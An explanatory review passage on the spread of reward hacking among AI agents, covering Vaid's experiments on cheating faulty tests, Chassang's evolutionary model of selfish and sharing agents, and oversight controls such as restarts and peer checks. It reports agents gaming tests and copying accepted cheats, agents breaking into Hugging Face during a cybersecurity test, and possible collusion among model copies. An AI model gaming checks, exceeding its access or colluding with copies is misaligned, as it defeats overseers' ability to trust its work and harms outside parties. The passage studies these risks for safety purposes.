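Cheating can spread among agents even if none of them reproduces. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents after registering the designs and predictions. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would always fail. Agents were instructed not to write code to suit the tests, and to stop and report any task they could not complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass.

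Agents working alone cheated 7 per cent of the time. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared record of their code, which marked code as accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was empty, 33 per cent cheated. A follow-up experiment traced the higher rate to a sentence telling agents that code passing the tests would be accepted. Of 68 lone agents who saw that sentence, 30 cheated, compared with 4 of 68 team members who saw an empty record but not that sentence.

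Of the agents who saw a teammate's accepted cheat in the record, 94 per cent cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. Most agents still copied the cheat when it was marked as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer approved only one of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheats also cheated.

Vaid suggests that agents may treat acceptance as permission, which fits the effect of changing only the label. Vaid's second explanation is that the record shows agents how to cheat, because it includes working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. This would explain why agents copied even rejected cheats.

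Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, but the effect also appeared in every other OpenAI model tested and in two small open models. It did not appear in Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. In each network, one agent was designed to cheat and 64 were designed to be honest. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44 per cent cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. Where the honest agents stayed silent, cheating rose from 11 per cent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 per cent three rounds later.

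The network results are harder to interpret than the experiments with a shared record. Eleven per cent of the 191 agents free to choose in each network is about 21 agents, but the planted cheater had only six neighbours, so most of the early cheats must have started independently. A separate experiment suggests why. In it, 14 per cent of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while none cheated after seeing an empty record. The spread also depended on the task. The networks worked on two problems, and no agent cheated in 3,055 submissions on the second.

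The cheating spread by imitation rather than reproduction. Vaid fixed the number of agents and their weights never changed, so a successful cheater left no additional agents, and only its way of solving the problem multiplied. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated again on a new problem, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. The effect was much weaker when a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, with figures of 39 and 32 per cent.

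Written messages can spread a behaviour from one agent to another. *Interactive Alignment* (Chassang, 2026) discusses the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. One agent had started a message board. About ten hours later, a new agent with the same task found the board and received the first agent's findings, along with a mistaken belief about how the task was scored. The new agent accepted that belief and went on to organize hundreds of other agents. Reports of the incident do not suggest that any agent made full copies of itself, so Chassang compares the process to the spread of memes, ideas that pass from mind to mind.

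### Principles that compete

Chassang's own model covers the next step, in which agents reproduce. Half of the agents grow barley and half grow hops, and they must trade to make beer. Each agent then decides how much beer to give to people and how much to invest in acquiring new farms, which inherit its principles.

The model makes strong assumptions. People choose the principles at the start but have no control afterwards. Agents can read a partner's principles before trading, and none can produce beer alone. Agents cannot use what they give to people for their own expansion.

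If agents give away half their beer and trade with anyone, a selfish newcomer that gives nothing expands twice as fast and takes over. Agents can resist by refusing to trade with selfish partners. But when all agents share, one that trades with anyone does just as well as one that refuses selfish partners, so the practice of refusing can disappear by chance, and selfish agents can then spread. Chassang therefore considers "norm enforcers", which also refuse partners that don't have the same rule about whom to refuse.

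Let u be the fraction of selfish agents and s the share of beer that norm enforcers give away. A selfish agent finds a willing partner with probability u and keeps everything. A norm enforcer finds one with probability 1 − u and keeps 1 − s. Norm enforcers therefore expand faster only if

(1 − s)(1 − u) > u

which means that u must be below (1 − s)/(2 − s). If they give away half, the limit is one third. With 20 per cent selfish agents, norm enforcers expand at a rate of 0.4 and selfish agents at 0.2. With 40 per cent, the rates are 0.3 and 0.4, and sharing collapses.

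A small number of selfish agents cannot reach that limit by selection alone, but repeated changes to principles can carry a finite population past it by chance. Returning is harder, because norm enforcers would have to grow from nothing to two thirds of the population. If changes are very rare and equally likely in both directions, the population spends a fraction of its time with only norm enforcers equal to

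(1 − s)^(N−1) / [1 + (1 − s)^(N−1)]

where N is the number of agents. With ten agents giving away half their beer, that is about 0.2 per cent.

Chassang proposes "pragmatic" norm enforcers, which share and exclude others only when there are enough enforcers, and otherwise behave much like selfish agents. In theory, populations of this type share at least half of the time if the threshold for sharing is high enough (two thirds of the population when they give away half).

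To test these ideas, Chassang ran simulations in which a language model made the decisions for 100 farms over 100 rounds. After every round, the model revised each farm's written principles, and on average a quarter of the farms had one principle overwritten. Every farm began with a rule to give people at least half of its beer, though the pragmatic version of the rule allowed 30 per cent when a partner did not share.

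| Starting principles | Beer produced | Beer given to people | Share given to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share, and trade with anyone | 17,016 | 2,371 | 13.9% |
| Also refuse partners that do not share | 15,787 | 3,412 | 21.6% |
| Also refuse partners without such rules | 13,034 | 3,472 | 26.7% |
| Pragmatic version | 13,162 | 4,334 | 33.0% |

Enforcement slowed the decline but did not stop it. In the last 20 rounds, the share given to people was about 6 per cent under each of the first three sets of principles. It also fell under the pragmatic version but stayed higher. The main results do not distinguish the effect of selection from that of constant rewriting, which may remove a principle more easily than it restores one. Chassang chose high rates of replacement and rewriting to save computing time, so the simulations do not predict how fast real agents would change.

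Chassang's model is less favourable to cooperation than Frank's model of policing, because the benefit of sharing goes to people, who are outside the population. In Frank's model, restraint makes the group itself more productive. A group in Chassang's model that gives away half its beer expands half as fast as a selfish group, so selection between groups would also work against sharing.

### Copies of one model as clones

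Agents that share a model are clones in the relevant sense only if they are also alike in everything else that gets copied, including notes and instructions. Chassang's simulated farms all used the same language model, but their behaviour diverged because each farm inherited its own written principles.

Identical copies of a model won't necessarily serve its developer. Body cells share an interest in the body because it carries their genes into the next generation, but copies of a model have no comparable tie to the company that trained it. If a model was trained to seek doors but learned to seek red things, every copy will seek red things. Their shared origin could make the problem worse, because copies that pursue the same unintended goal have less reason to obstruct one another.

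It is also uncertain whether copies would favour one another. Cells evolved restraint over many generations because it helped their relatives, and copies of a language model have no such history. In Vaid's experiment, a reviewer running the same model as the agents it checked rejected 171 of their 172 cheats. But the reviewer had nothing to gain by approving them, so the result does not show what copies would do if honest reviewing interfered with a goal they shared.

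### Tying the reproduction of AI to people's

In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?* (2025), Rainey argues that growing dependence between people and AI could eventually lead selection to act on the two as a unit. The combination would also have to reproduce and pass on its traits. For example, parents might give each child a copy of the family's AI, which could not be copied in any other way. An AI that harmed the family's chances of having children would then reduce its own chances of being copied.

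This would be an egalitarian union, like the one between a cell and its mitochondria. The biology of such unions suggests three difficulties, though these are inferences because nobody has tried the arrangement.

Tying an AI's copying to the reproduction of the family that owns it would work less well if the AI could also spread between households, because it could then multiply without helping the family. Another difficulty is that human generations last decades, while developers replace AI models within months. Shared reproduction would also favour AI that increased the number of children people had, even if this did not serve their wishes or welfare. Central control of copying avoids these problems, but it depends on the people in charge choosing well and keeping control.

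### Restarts, permission and peer checks

Three controls on agents have approximate counterparts in biology. The matches in the table are inferences, and each breaks down at some point.

| Control on agents | Closest biological counterpart | Where the match breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Restarting from a fixed model | Single-cell bottleneck | A restart restores a chosen version, while a bottleneck exposes each new variant to selection |
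| Central permission to copy | Mitochondria's reliance on proteins from the nucleus | Agents may already be able to copy themselves without permission |
| Peer checking | Worker policing in honeybees | Workers gain genetically by policing, while agents check because of their training or instructions |

Vaid's results with fresh agents are direct evidence that restarts help, since most of the effect of seeing a cheat disappeared. But 32 per cent of fresh agents cheated even when the earlier agent had not seen a cheat, and a restart cannot remove a fault in the model itself. Restarts are also weakened when new agents can read about the earlier agents' experience, as they did on the Hugging Face message board, much as fusion between mould colonies undid the effect of their single-celled spores. A restart should therefore work better if developers also clear or inspect the notes and shared files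 that new agents can read.

Requiring agents to get central permission before copying themselves has had little testing beyond systems such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, where people wrote the rule for choosing parents and kept the agents isolated. Rana and Singh would add records of each agent's ancestry, signed versions that developers can revoke, and a ban on agents acquiring cloud computing on their own. Such rules could stop unauthorized copying but not imitation, which requires only that agents can read one another's work. The mitochondria that disable pollen gain at the nucleus's expense even though they depend on it. By analogy, agents that need permission to copy could gain by influencing the tests people use to decide whether to grant it.

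Peer checking has the most direct evidence, and its timing seems to matter. When a team's record contained one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated if nobody objected, 12 did after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 did after two warnings. Once the record marked a cheat as accepted, 82 per cent of agents still cheated after a warning. Vaid therefore recommends that systems accept work only after it passes hidden tests, and that warnings reach the team before the work is accepted.

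The cheats that the AI reviewer rejected stayed in the record, where other agents could still learn from them. Honeybee workers, by contrast, destroy the eggs they reject. Vaid proposes testing whether deleting rejected cheats would stop them from spreading.
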